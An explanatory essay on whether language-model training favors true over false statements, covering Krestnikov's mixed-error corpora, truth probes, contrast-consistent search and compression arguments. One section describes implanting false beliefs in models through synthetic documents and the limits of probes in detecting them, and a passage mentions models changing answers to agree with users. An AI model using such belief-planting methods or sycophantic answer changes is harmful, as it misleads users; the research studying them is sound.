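Liu and colleagues' models could solve equations before they were trained on any errors. To test whether prediction by itself favors correct answers, researchers have to train models from scratch on text that contains both correct and wrong ones. Krestnikov has done this in more than 500 training runs. Version 4 of Krestnikov's paper, from November 2026, replaces the measure that the first version relied on, and several of the original claims don't hold under the new one.

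### Two solutions to every problem

The main corpus contains 5,000 mathematics problems of four kinds: multi-step arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and differentiation. A program writes the solutions step by step. Each problem appears twice in the same format, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and no label shows which is correct.

One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to get 6x + 15 and ends with 2x + 15. In the corpus with random errors, a step goes wrong in an arbitrary way, so the last line might be 2x + 11. In the corpus with coherent errors, every wrong solution to a problem of this type follows the same false rule. That rule might be the bracket error from Liu and colleagues' study, which gives 6x + 5 and then 2x + 5. In a second set of corpora, each problem has only one solution, which is correct for half of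 the problems and wrong for the other half.

Krestnikov trained transformers with 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters, and in later experiments models with up to 3.08 billion. Each test compares the probabilities a model gives to correct and wrong solutions to new problems. Since both kinds of solution are equally common and look alike, any difference should come from the structure of the errors. The experiment therefore bears on the fourth premise of the compression argument, that errors are too varied for a false account to compete with the true one.

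### Why pair accuracy misleads

The first version mainly reported pair accuracy, the percentage of test problems on which the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one particular wrong one. This measure works reasonably well if each problem has only one possible wrong solution, but not if it has several.

Suppose there are two false rules (N = 2), and the program picks one at random for each wrong solution. On a new problem, a model that has learned the frequencies perfectly will assign 50% probability to the correct solution and 25% to each of the two wrong ones. The correct solution is always more probable than the wrong one it is paired with, so the model's pair accuracy is 100%. Yet the model puts half of its probability on wrong solutions, the same share as in the training data.

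Version 4 instead uses the aggregate share, which counts all the wrong solutions together:

P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false))

With two false rules, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 50%. With ten false rules, each wrong solution gets 5%, so the share is still 50% and pair accuracy is still 100%. Random errors raise the same problem, because the program can usually produce many different wrong solutions, about eight per problem on average in one test set.

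A perfect compressor of these corpora would also have a share of 50%, since matching the frequencies minimizes the loss. A model with a share of 59% would need about 0.024 more bits per answer than one at 50%, if all of its probability went to the listed solutions. So the training loss doesn't reward a preference for correct answers on new problems, even when the errors are random.

A model could also learn the rules of algebra perfectly and still have a share of 50% if it had learned equally well how often people break them. The share therefore measures which solutions the model predicts, not whether it represents the true rule.

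### Random errors

After training on random errors, the largest of the four original models, with 86 million parameters, had a share of 59.0%, which is 9 points above the neutral value. Its pair accuracy of 87.4%, 37 points above neutral, had suggested a much stronger preference for correct solutions. By the share, the smaller models showed no preference on this corpus, although their pair accuracy had suggested one that grew steadily with size.

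The aggregate share is also biased, because it adds up the probabilities of many wrong strings and an imprecise model gives a little probability to each. In an extreme case, Krestnikov tested models trained on clean Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing one name in a paragraph with each of about 2,800 alternatives. These models had never seen a corrupted paragraph, so they should have scored close to 100%, but they scored between 1.7% and 5.6%. A low share is therefore poor evidence that a small model prefers errors.

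The share can also be too high, because it ignores any probability the model gives to strings outside the list of possible wrong solutions. Suppose a model gives 50% to the correct solution, 35% to the listed wrong ones, and 15% to mistakes that the program never makes. Its share is then 0.5 / 0.85, or 59%. So the result might mean that the model hasn't fully learned the distribution of the errors, rather than that it gives the correct solution more than half of its probability. This would still fit the idea that varied errors are harder to predict than a rule, but the correct solution's advantage might shrink as the model got better at predicting the errors.

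In further runs, each problem had one correct solution and two or four random wrong ones. The table shows the results for models with 86 million parameters, as percentages averaged over two runs. The fourth column includes only problems whose correct and wrong solutions have the same length.

| Wrong solutions per problem | Share if the model matched frequencies | Measured share | Measured share, equal lengths | Pair accuracy |
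|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 57.3 | 88.7 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 44.9 | 40.9 | 79.4 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 36.1 | 31.4 | 76.3 |

The first row differs from the 59.0% above because these runs used a broader set of test problems. The share falls as errors become more common, but it stays above the frequency of correct solutions. When only a fifth of the solutions were correct, the model assigned about a third of the probability to the correct one.

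The models trained on random errors also wrote more correct answers than those trained on a coherent false rule. On 500 new problems, the smallest models got 30.5% and 20.8% right, respectively. With 86 million parameters, the figures were 52.8% and 35.6%. Neither model could do the multi-step arithmetic. The share of correct written answers is the only measure in version 4 that separates the two kinds of training below 86 million parameters.

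However, the models wrote these answers by choosing the most probable token at each step, which favors correct solutions for much the same reason as pair accuracy does. If the correct solution has 50% of the probability and eight wrong ones split the other half, at about 6% each, the correct solution is the most probable. A model can thus answer correctly most of the time without giving correct solutions more total probability than wrong ones, provided that people who are wrong disagree with each other.

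### One coherent false rule

When all the errors of a given type followed one false rule, the models' shares were between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes most of this apparent slight preference for the false rule to length. The false rules require less work, so the wrong solutions are 0.58 tokens shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities because they have fewer tokens to predict. On problems where both solutions have the same length, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%. In the corpora that give each problem only one solution, they were 49.3% to 49.9%.

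If the false rule is more common than the true one, the models favor it. With 60% of the solutions wrong, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the false solution the higher probability on 72% of the test problems. This rose to 85% with 70% wrong and 90% with 80% wrong. Each figure is 100% minus the pair accuracy, and vote-splitting doesn't affect it because each problem has only one wrong solution. But the figures exaggerate the size of the preference, since a model that matched frequencies perfectly would give the false solution 60% of the probability in the first case and so prefer it on every problem.

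For random errors, earlier versions of the paper reported that the correct answer stayed ahead even when 90% of the solutions were wrong, with a pair accuracy of 67%. A later evaluation gives 59.9%, and version 4 no longer treats the result as evidence of a preference. If the 90% is spread evenly over a dozen wrong solutions, each accounts for only 7.5%, less than the 10% for the correct one.

The result for coherent errors is the most secure in the paper, and it is a counterexample to any general claim that learning to predict text favors the truth. It also agrees with the calculation for the pupil who forgets to carry, in which the false rule belonged in the shortest description as much as the true one did.

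### The claim that Krestnikov withdrew

In the first version, adding more false rules raised pair accuracy. Models with 3.5 million parameters scored 46.6% with one false rule, 77.6% with two and 88.3% with ten. Each rule was short, but the program chose among them at random, so describing each choice took extra bits. Krestnikov concluded that the preference for correct answers grows with the description length of the false system.

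Measurements with gzip seemed to support this. Across nine sets of test solutions, pair accuracy tended to be higher the better gzip compressed the correct solutions relative to the wrong ones, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

Version 4 repeats the test with the aggregate share. Pair accuracy again rises, from 47% to 79%, but the share stays flat. A model that only matches frequencies should show the jump between one rule and two, because its wrong solutions go from one string with 50% of the probability to two strings with 25% each.

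Krestnikov also built a series of false systems with increasingly long descriptions. If description length determined the preference, the share should have risen with each increase in length. It didn't, and only the system with a single false rule differed from the rest. Version 4 therefore presents both experiments as negative results and withdraws the claim, which people still quote widely.

Code lengths don't support the original claim, which assumed that a compressor would choose the shorter of the true system and the false one. A compressor of a mixed corpus has to describe both. Choosing between two false rules takes 1 bit for every wrong solution, and choosing among ten takes 3.3 bits, but the compressor has to encode the wrong solutions however many bits they take. It can't save those bits by giving correct solutions more than half of the probability, because this would lengthen the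 codes for the wrong ones.

### A selector that the model can learn

Another experiment in version 4 compares two corpora that differ in whether anything in a problem predicts which false rule produced its wrong solution. For models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, the share was about 55% to 57% when the model could not learn to predict the rule and 43% to 45% when it could.

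This difference of about 12 points has two possible explanations. The first is compression. A model that can learn the selector no longer needs extra bits to predict which wrong solution will appear, so errors are no longer harder to compress than correct answers. If this is right, it weakens the fourth premise, because real misconceptions usually come with clues, such as a pupil's earlier answers on the same page.

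The second reading is that the corpora differ in some other way that affects the share. Krestnikov didn't match them in other respects, and in the experiments with a single rule, a length difference of half a token was enough to shift the share. The first reading also doesn't explain why the share falls below 50%, because removing a disadvantage should make the wrong solutions only as probable as the correct ones. Version 4 leaves the cause open and offers compression only as an interpretation. The models with more than a billion parameters were trained on less than half of their data, so longer training might change the result.

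### Solutions that include a check

A short false rule can still have consequences that are hard to predict. Krestnikov tested this by adding a check to each solution, such as substituting the answer to an equation back into it. The two sides are equal if the answer is correct, and otherwise differ by an amount that depends on the details of the problem.

In the smallest model, pair accuracy was 70.9% with the check, compared with 47.2% for ordinary coherent errors. Solutions to the same kinds of problem scored 44.3% without the check. The benefit depended on the type of check. Pair accuracy was 96% when the check undid a chain of arithmetic, but 35% when it used the slope of a curve to predict a nearby point, because that method leaves a small discrepancy even when the slope is right.

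This is the most promising result in the paper for the compression argument, because human knowledge is full of such checks. For example, when an engineer uses a false formula and the bridge sags, someone writes about it. But the experiment has the same weakness as the earlier ones, since Krestnikov measured only pair accuracy, which compares whole solutions. The digits left over at the end of the wrong solution are hard to predict, so they lower its probability even if the model gave the false step the same probability as the correct one.

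An earlier version also reported that checks help less in larger models, with pair accuracy falling to about 61% at 86 million parameters. Version 4 draws no conclusion from this. In the random-error experiments, pair accuracy exceeded the share by 53 points in the smallest model and by 28 in the largest, so a decline in pair accuracy may be caused by the measure alone.

### What small models of mathematics can show

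A fairly modest version of the original contrast remains. At 86 million parameters, the model favors correct solutions somewhat more than their frequency would predict when errors are random, and about in proportion to their frequency when errors follow one rule.

It is unclear whether even this holds outside mathematics. Krestnikov replaced the names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, either at random or consistently (every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo"). Pair accuracy was about 70% for random replacements and 46% to 49% for consistent ones. But a model that matched frequencies would score close to 100% on the random replacements, so the 70% figure is not very informative. On paragraphs with a single consistent replacement of the same length, the average share was 52.4%, close to neutral. Only 25 paragraphs met those conditions, and even models trained on clean text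 had a share of just 70% or so on them.

Like the multiplication example, these problems have answers that follow short rules, which most facts about geography or history don't. The models have also learned nothing outside their corpus, so a false rule of algebra doesn't conflict with any knowledge of physics or accounting. The experiments can show that prediction doesn't automatically favor truth, but not how many popular misconceptions are like the coherent false rule, or whether a model trained on trillions of words would have enough other knowledge to distinguish such a rule from a true one.

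### Implanting false facts

One way to study the effect of other knowledge is to teach a false claim to a model that already knows a lot. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they started with a detailed description of a world in which it is true. A language model then wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents from that world. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

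The claims varied in plausibility. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted recent news that the model had probably seen, or were subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible claims, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square, contradicted basic knowledge.

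Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the models used the claims or merely repeated them. One model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In other tests, they told a model that its recent training had contained something false, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

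Most of the claims persisted. The models applied them to indirectly related questions and often defended them in the debates with details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. One model mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

The least plausible claims were fragile. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it.

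Given the true law, the inverse cube law takes only a few extra bits to describe, enough to change a 2 into a 3. If a short description were all that mattered, this claim should have been among the easiest to implant. It was probably hard to implant because it contradicts so much else, including the orbits of the planets and worked examples in physics textbooks. Another of the claims was about whether a golfer turned down a contract in 2022, and very little else depends on that. This supports the compression argument for subjects in which facts are closely connected, and suggests that checks like those in Krestnikov's experiment can matter in large models.

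But the study doesn't separate the effect of connections from the effect of frequency. The model had already read the correct law of gravity many thousands of times, and had probably read much less about the golfer. The order of training also matters. The model saw the truth first, and the invented documents never mentioned it as a possible alternative, so, unlike in the mathematics corpora, the two accounts didn't compete on equal terms.

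Slocum and colleagues also used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Probes trained on ordinary facts usually classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts they replaced as false, except for the least plausible claims.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to separate the false ones from the true ones. The probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier news. Even when they succeeded, the probes may have picked up on wording rather than disbelief, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

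Models hold false claims less firmly when the claims come from the prompt than when they come from extensive training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents that assume false facts, with a statement of the relevant false fact before each document. The statement indicates which account the document will follow. After this training, a model accepts false facts from its prompt more readily than an ordinary model does. But when someone argues with it over several turns, it gives them up more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. A model can therefore learn to write from a false account on request without holding to it very firmly.

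### Conflicting facts and formal style

The style of a text can affect which version of a claim a model learns when nothing else the model knows can confirm or refute the claim. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and two conflicting biographies for each, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. One version appeared in five texts in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other in five texts in another style, such as a novel's. The researchers trained Llama 2 on all the texts, then checked which version it gave the higher probability when both were stated in short, plain sentences.

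The model favored the newspaper version over the novel version in 64% of the tests, and over a social media version in 61%. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers. The model favored correct spelling over poor spelling in 60% of the tests. Pair accuracy is a reasonable measure here because there are only two versions and they are equally common. The results held even when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't just matching one style to another. The preference for newspapers over social media also grew with model size in the Pythia family, and two Chinese models showed the same preference in Chinese.

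The size of the effect depended on the type of fact. Newspapers beat novels in 80% of the tests on birth dates but only 55% of those on employers.

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they trained a model on conflicting reports about the same people from two groups of newspapers. They invented the newspapers so that the model could not already have learned to favor either group. For some of the people, further texts in a neutral style supported one of the two versions. For the rest, the model saw only the conflicting reports. When the neutral texts supported both groups equally often, the model favored neither. The more often they supported one group over the other, the more the model favored that group, including on the people the neutral texts didn't cover. The same happened when the sources differed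 only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

The same method could undo the preference for formal writing. The preference disappeared when the neutral texts in the training data agreed equally often with newspapers and novels, and it reversed when nine out of ten neutral texts agreed with the novels.

So a model can apply what it has learned about a source to claims it can't check, and its preference for newspapers isn't a fixed preference for formal prose. This goes beyond matching the frequency of each claim, and it could help a model find the truth if reliable sources also agree most often with the rest of the text. But every biography in the experiment was invented, so the model learned to track agreement rather than truth. In a corpus where most texts repeat a misconception, the same process would favor the sources that repeat it.

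## Keeping track of which sources are reliable

The model trained on invented biographies learned which newspapers to favor on claims it couldn't check. A language model could do much the same with every page it reads. If accurate statements cluster in some documents and false ones in others, a page that calls Sydney the capital of Australia is more likely than most to get its next fact wrong. A model can encode such pages in fewer bits if it has a truth variable, an internal feature that tracks whether the current text is accurate.

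According to the calculations so far, a good compressor stores both true and false accounts without recording which are true. A truth variable might distinguish the true accounts from the false ones.

The AI researcher Collin Burns argued informally in 2022 that it helps a language model to represent whether a text is true. After several true statements, a model should predict that the next will be true as well, so this representation is useful in much the same way as representing whether a review is positive. Burns expected this to hold for models with more knowledge than people have, and wanted to read the feature directly from a model's internal activity. This is difficult because a model trained on human text also has to predict what people believe, and whether people believe a statement is a separate feature that resembles truth.

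Burns conjectured that a model will consistently represent only a few such features. For a random question, a model may benefit from representing whether a claim is true and whether a human would think so, but rarely from representing what Bill Gates would think. Burns guessed that one to three bits would be enough to identify the model's own view among the candidates, and that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

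One critic replied that language models are very good at role-play, so they might have hundreds of truth-like features, one for each worldview. Choosing among several hundred still takes only eight or nine bits of information, which is within Burns's margin. The critic's more serious point is that these worldviews would agree on most questions and disagree in complicated ways on the rest, and the majority might be wrong. It would then be hard to know what information to use to choose among them.

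### A truth bit shared by two statements

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) turns Burns's intuition into a calculation. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones.

They test it with sequences of four tokens, x y x′ y′. Here x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). For each sequence, the program that generates the data makes both attributes correct with probability ρ. Otherwise, it draws each attribute at random from the full list.

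Suppose there are 512 attributes and ρ is 0.99. A model that has memorized every correct attribute but doesn't use the first statement to predict y′ gives the correct attribute about 99% of the probability and spreads the rest evenly over the whole list. The correct attribute then takes 0.014 bits and any other takes 15.6, for an average of 0.17 bits. A model that checks whether y matches g(x) can distinguish true sequences from false ones. After a true statement, y′ takes no bits, and after a false one it takes 9, the code length of a random choice from 512. The average is 0.09 bits, so the truth variable saves 0.08 bits.

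As the list of attributes gets longer, the saving approaches the entropy of the coin:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The coin's entropy is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99. The coin acts as a selector for two statements at once. The model needs those bits at y with or without a truth variable, but with one it doesn't need them again at y′.

To check whether falsehoods cluster, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned had happened. Among the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

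This is rather weak support. A "false" event is one that didn't happen, like the talks in "the talks did not take place", so an accurate report on a canceled summit might contain several. The clustering is also slight. Finding one false event raises the chance that another in the same article is false from about 2% to about 4%. This would save a predictor only about 0.0003 bits on the second label, compared with about 0.15 bits if all the labels in an article matched. Longer documents offer more evidence than one earlier statement, and falsehoods presumably cluster much more on conspiracy sites than in newspapers, but these figures don't measure either effect.

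### How the network computes it

In the simplest version of the model, a single layer combines information from x, y and x′. The subject x contributes the attribute that the network has memorized for it, and y contributes roughly the negative of itself. If y is correct, the two cancel and leave a short vector; otherwise both remain and the vector is longer.

The network then applies layer normalization, a standard transformer operation that rescales vectors to a fixed length. Rescaling a short vector enlarges everything left in it, including the prediction for y′, so the network is more confident after a true statement than after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalization, no linear classifier could separate true from false statements in this model's output at y.

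When all the parts of a one-layer network were trained with ρ at 0.99, it learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches, the network had memorized the correct attributes and predicted them confidently even in false sequences. A linear classifier could tell true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples. At about the same time, the network began to lower the probability of the correct attribute after a false statement. This order makes sense, since a network can't check y against g(x) before it has learned g(x).

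Truth encoding took longer to appear when ρ was higher. It still appeared at ρ = 0.999, but not at ρ = 1, where every training sequence is true and a truth variable saves no bits. However, in the simplest version, with fixed attention, it appeared even at ρ = 1. So saving bits may not be the only reason a network learns to encode truth.

Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same phases. Ravfogel and colleagues paired true sentences with true ones and false sentences with false ones, using one type of fact at a time, such as where people work.

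Pretrained models resemble the toy model in some respects. Llama 3 8B gave the correct word about 4.5 times as much probability after true sentences as after false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues then took the average difference between the model's internal activity on true and false sentences and added it to the activity in one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences.

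In Pythia-6.9B, the phases overlapped. Between training steps 3,000 and 80,000, the share of facts the model could complete rose from 24% to 82%. Over the same period, a linear classifier's score for detecting whether the preceding text was true rose from 0.59 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalization creates the separation in this model. The separation emerges gradually over many layers, so large models may compute it differently.

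### Truthful personas

A page's style can also indicate how reliable it is, a cue that Ravfogel and colleagues deliberately left out of their toy data. No source is right about everything, but *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that sources which tend to be accurate share other features, such as a formal style, and that a model groups them into a truthful persona. Once the model recognizes this persona in a source, it can predict accurate statements from that source on topics where it has never seen it.

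Joshi and colleagues' first piece of evidence comes from Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. A linear classifier could predict whether Alpaca's answer to a TruthfulQA question would be truthful, using only the model's internal activity as it read the question. The classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was about 65%, which was better than chance but far from reliable. They think it probably detects the style of a question or a false assumption in it.

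They also trained Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%. The share of truthful answers, as scored by an automatic judge, rose from 39% to 74%, even though the questions are factually unrelated. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, shouldn't help with a question about climate. Training on false answers reduced the share to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't improve it. Training on 20% of the questions worked as well as training on 80%, which suggests that the training mostly brought out something the model already had.

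Some of this improvement may come from learning that the right answer to a TruthfulQA question is often "no". On a separate set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so untruthfulness carried over to new questions more clearly than truthfulness did.

The most controlled evidence comes from small transformers trained on invented arithmetic. Each operator has a true meaning and a false one, and each equation begins with the name of the agent who wrote it. Some agents usually use the true meanings, and others the false ones. Joshi and colleagues trained a network on equations from three agents who used all four operators and four agents who used only three. They tested how it would complete equations that contained the fourth operator and were attributed to agents in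 the second group.

When two of the first three agents were consistently truthful and the third was untruthful, the network predicted true answers from the most truthful of the four new agents and false answers from the least truthful. In another version, each of the first three agents was truthful on a different pair of operators, so there was no truthful persona to learn. The network then predicted false answers from the most truthful new agent, because the earlier agent most like it was wrong about the fourth operator.

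Linear classifiers could recover both the true answer (92% to 100% of the time) and the false one (79% to 96%) from the network's internal activity, whichever agent it was imitating. The network seems to compute both answers and then use the persona to select one, as the code lengths for the pupil who forgets to carry would suggest.

### Frequent answers and true answers

Neither of these toy worlds contains anything that makes the true answers true. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the correct attribute in their four-token sequences is just the most frequent one for each subject. The false ones are random. If nearly every sequence gave Sydney as Australia's capital, the network would memorize Sydney, treat a page that said Canberra as unreliable, and become less confident that the page's next statement was correct. Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of each operator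 to call true. In their experiments with two truthful and two untruthful agents, swapping the labels would not change the kind of data the network sees.

Shared misconceptions make the symmetry stronger. Suppose each subject has one correct attribute and one popular false attribute, and the coin determines which set a sequence uses. Encoding y′ takes H(ρ) bits on average without the outcome of the coin and none with it, so the saving is H(ρ), the same as for random errors and a long list of attributes. But the variable now records only which of two accounts the author follows. With random errors, true and false statements at least differ in what follows them, since y′ takes 9 bits after a false statement and none after a true one.

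A better argument for truth depends on connections between subjects. A model could learn from ordinary facts which sources are careful, as with the invented newspapers, and then give more weight to what those sources say about a myth. This would favor the truth if those sources are also right about disputed facts, but not if they share the error, as medical textbooks did with stomach ulcers. Joshi and colleagues accept that under their hypothesis, a model couldn't generalize to contexts where its training data contained no truthful statements.

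Burns hoped that if a prompt contained many very difficult questions with correct answers, a good predictor might continue it as if the author were more reliable than any in its training data. But the model would still have to work out that author's answers, so a truth variable could help only if the rest of the model was already able to do that.

### Searching for truth without labels

To find a truth variable in a model that knows more than its developers, Burns needed a method that didn't depend on people labeling statements as true or false. Burns and three colleagues described one, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It has four steps:

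1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the model's internal activity on both versions, and adjust it to remove the average difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No".
3. Use a linear probe to turn each recording into a probability that the answer is true. Call these p⁺ and p⁻.
4. Adjust the probe to minimize [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)², averaged over all the questions.

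The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term discourages the probe from giving both a probability of one half. CCS averaged about 71% accuracy on a range of tasks, compared with 67% for the models' own answers.

However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions, not just truth, satisfies these conditions perfectly. For example, both terms would be zero if a probe set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and did the reverse for the rest. In practice, the property a probe finds depends on what is most prominent in the model's activity.

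Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind demonstrated this with movie reviews and the model Chinchilla. They randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at separating positive reviews from negative ones. The other two methods instead separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", as did many of the CCS probes. When the prompts included an opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the tone of the review.

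In a subtler test, the prompt described Alice as someone who always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on questions about companies, while the other methods mostly gave correct ones. It isn't certain that any of these probes track Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe for movie reviews may just detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt.

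They also disagree with Burns's conjecture. Representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps to predict text from the internet. The break-even calculation for repeated myths supports this argument.

### Telling facts from popular misconceptions

Truth probes trained on labeled statements do better. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reexamines probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. A classifier given only the wording of the statements is close to chance on most of their datasets, so the probes must be detecting more than style. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where wording alone gave 49%. But in a 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on "larger than" statements was 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements, so far below chance that it must have learned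 something that reversed when the comparison did.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes in early layers mainly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, and that a more general truth signal appears only in later layers.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found evidence both for a few general truth-like features and for many narrower ones. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four, but were close to chance at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on all of them, so some general direction exists. Ying and colleagues also isolated directions that worked for only one or some kinds of truth.

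The general direction's success with fiction raises doubt about what it represents. The fiction dataset labels "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, although the event never happened. The direction may therefore track agreement with an established account, which can also be a popular myth.

Other evidence suggests that models separate truth from what a particular speaker believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They applied truth probes to false claims those figures would have accepted, such as that light travels through an "aether". On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, training the model to speak as these people raised the claims' scores by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended the claims just 14% of the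 time, compared with 65% for true claims from the same period. The model's internal direction for what a character would accept was nearly perpendicular to its direction for truth.

This is good evidence against the idea that a model's truth variable just follows the character it is playing. But almost all modern writing about the aether says it doesn't exist, so a probe for the modern consensus would give the same result.

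Misconceptions that people still hold are a harder test. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with measures based on a model's output, such as how much its answers vary, in 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The two approaches detected errors equally well on ordinary questions, but probes did far better on questions designed to elicit misconceptions. So models may contain information about which answers are right that their stated confidence doesn't reveal. The probes may instead be exploiting negative wording in the right answers.

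*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OLMo 3 labels claims by what is true or by what sounds true, using checkpoints its developers released from many points in its training. Each prompt contained correctly labeled claims that were either obviously true or obviously false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. These examples fit both "label what is true" and "label what sounds true". The model then had to label surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, or common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

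The model repeatedly switched between the two interpretations, sometimes between nearby checkpoints, even after trillions of tokens. Across all the tests, larger models followed the deeper pattern more often, but they also reverted to the shallower one. The training loss appeared stable throughout. This suggests that the two interpretations give nearly the same code length on ordinary text, probably because most of what sounds true there is true. Separating them shortens the code only on the few passages where they differ, and Wen and colleagues suspect that the features needed for this compete for limited capacity with simpler ones learned earlier.

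## How much data and capacity a truthful model needs

A model that separates what is true from what merely sounds true takes more bits to describe than one that doesn't, and it predicts only a small part of human writing better. The fifth premise of the compression argument is that there is enough text for the better predictions on that small part to save more bits than the longer model adds.

### When a longer model wins

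Suppose model A takes L_A bits to describe and encodes each relevant token in a bits on average. Model B is more accurate but longer. It takes L_B bits to describe and encodes each relevant token in b bits. For N relevant tokens, the two-part codes take L_A + Na and L_B + Nb bits, so B's is shorter when

N > (L_B − L_A) / (a − b).

B gives the shorter total description once the number of relevant tokens exceeds the extra model bits divided by the bits saved per token. If B takes 50,000 more bits and saves 0.01 bits per relevant token, the two descriptions are equally long at 5 million relevant tokens.

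The relevant tokens are those on which the two models' predictions differ. A better theory of digestion doesn't help predict football reports. If one token in 10,000 is relevant, the crossover comes at 50 billion tokens of ordinary text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 300 times as many. With these figures, the fifth premise holds easily.

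The compression argument can still fail for a truth that hardly any text depends on. Suppose that the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers takes 5,000 bits to describe and saves 10 bits on each pathology report that mentions spiral bacteria. The theory then shortens the description only if there are more than 500 such reports, and in 1980 there were only a few.

The formula also doesn't favor truth, since model B is whichever model predicts the text better.

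### Past the second crossover

Marty and colleagues, in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether neural networks change from one solution to another at the points where the two-part code predicts a change. They treat a network trained on N examples as if it chose the predictor p that minimizes

L(p) + N · D(p* ‖ p).

Here L(p) is the description length of the predictor p, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits per label used when encoding with p instead of the true probabilities p*.

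Their illustration is the task of telling water birds from land birds in photographs. A simple predictor looks at the background, because most photographs of water birds show water. A robust predictor looks at the bird itself. It takes longer to describe, but it still works when a duck is standing in a field. A Bayes-optimal predictor uses every available cue, including cues to the environment e that a photograph comes from:

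p(y|x) = Σ_e p(y|x, e) p(e|x).

The Bayes-optimal predictor computes how likely each environment is given the image x, then averages the predictions of the label y for each environment, weighted by those probabilities. With little data, the simple predictor has the shortest two-part code. With more data, the robust predictor can have the shortest code, and with still more, the Bayes-optimal one can, though it may fail in an environment absent from its training data.

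Marty and colleagues used small networks to predict whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one test, the digit's shape determined the label, and its color matched the label in 75% of the images. A predictor that uses only color needs 0.81 bits per label, and one that identifies every shape correctly needs none, but color is much easier to learn.

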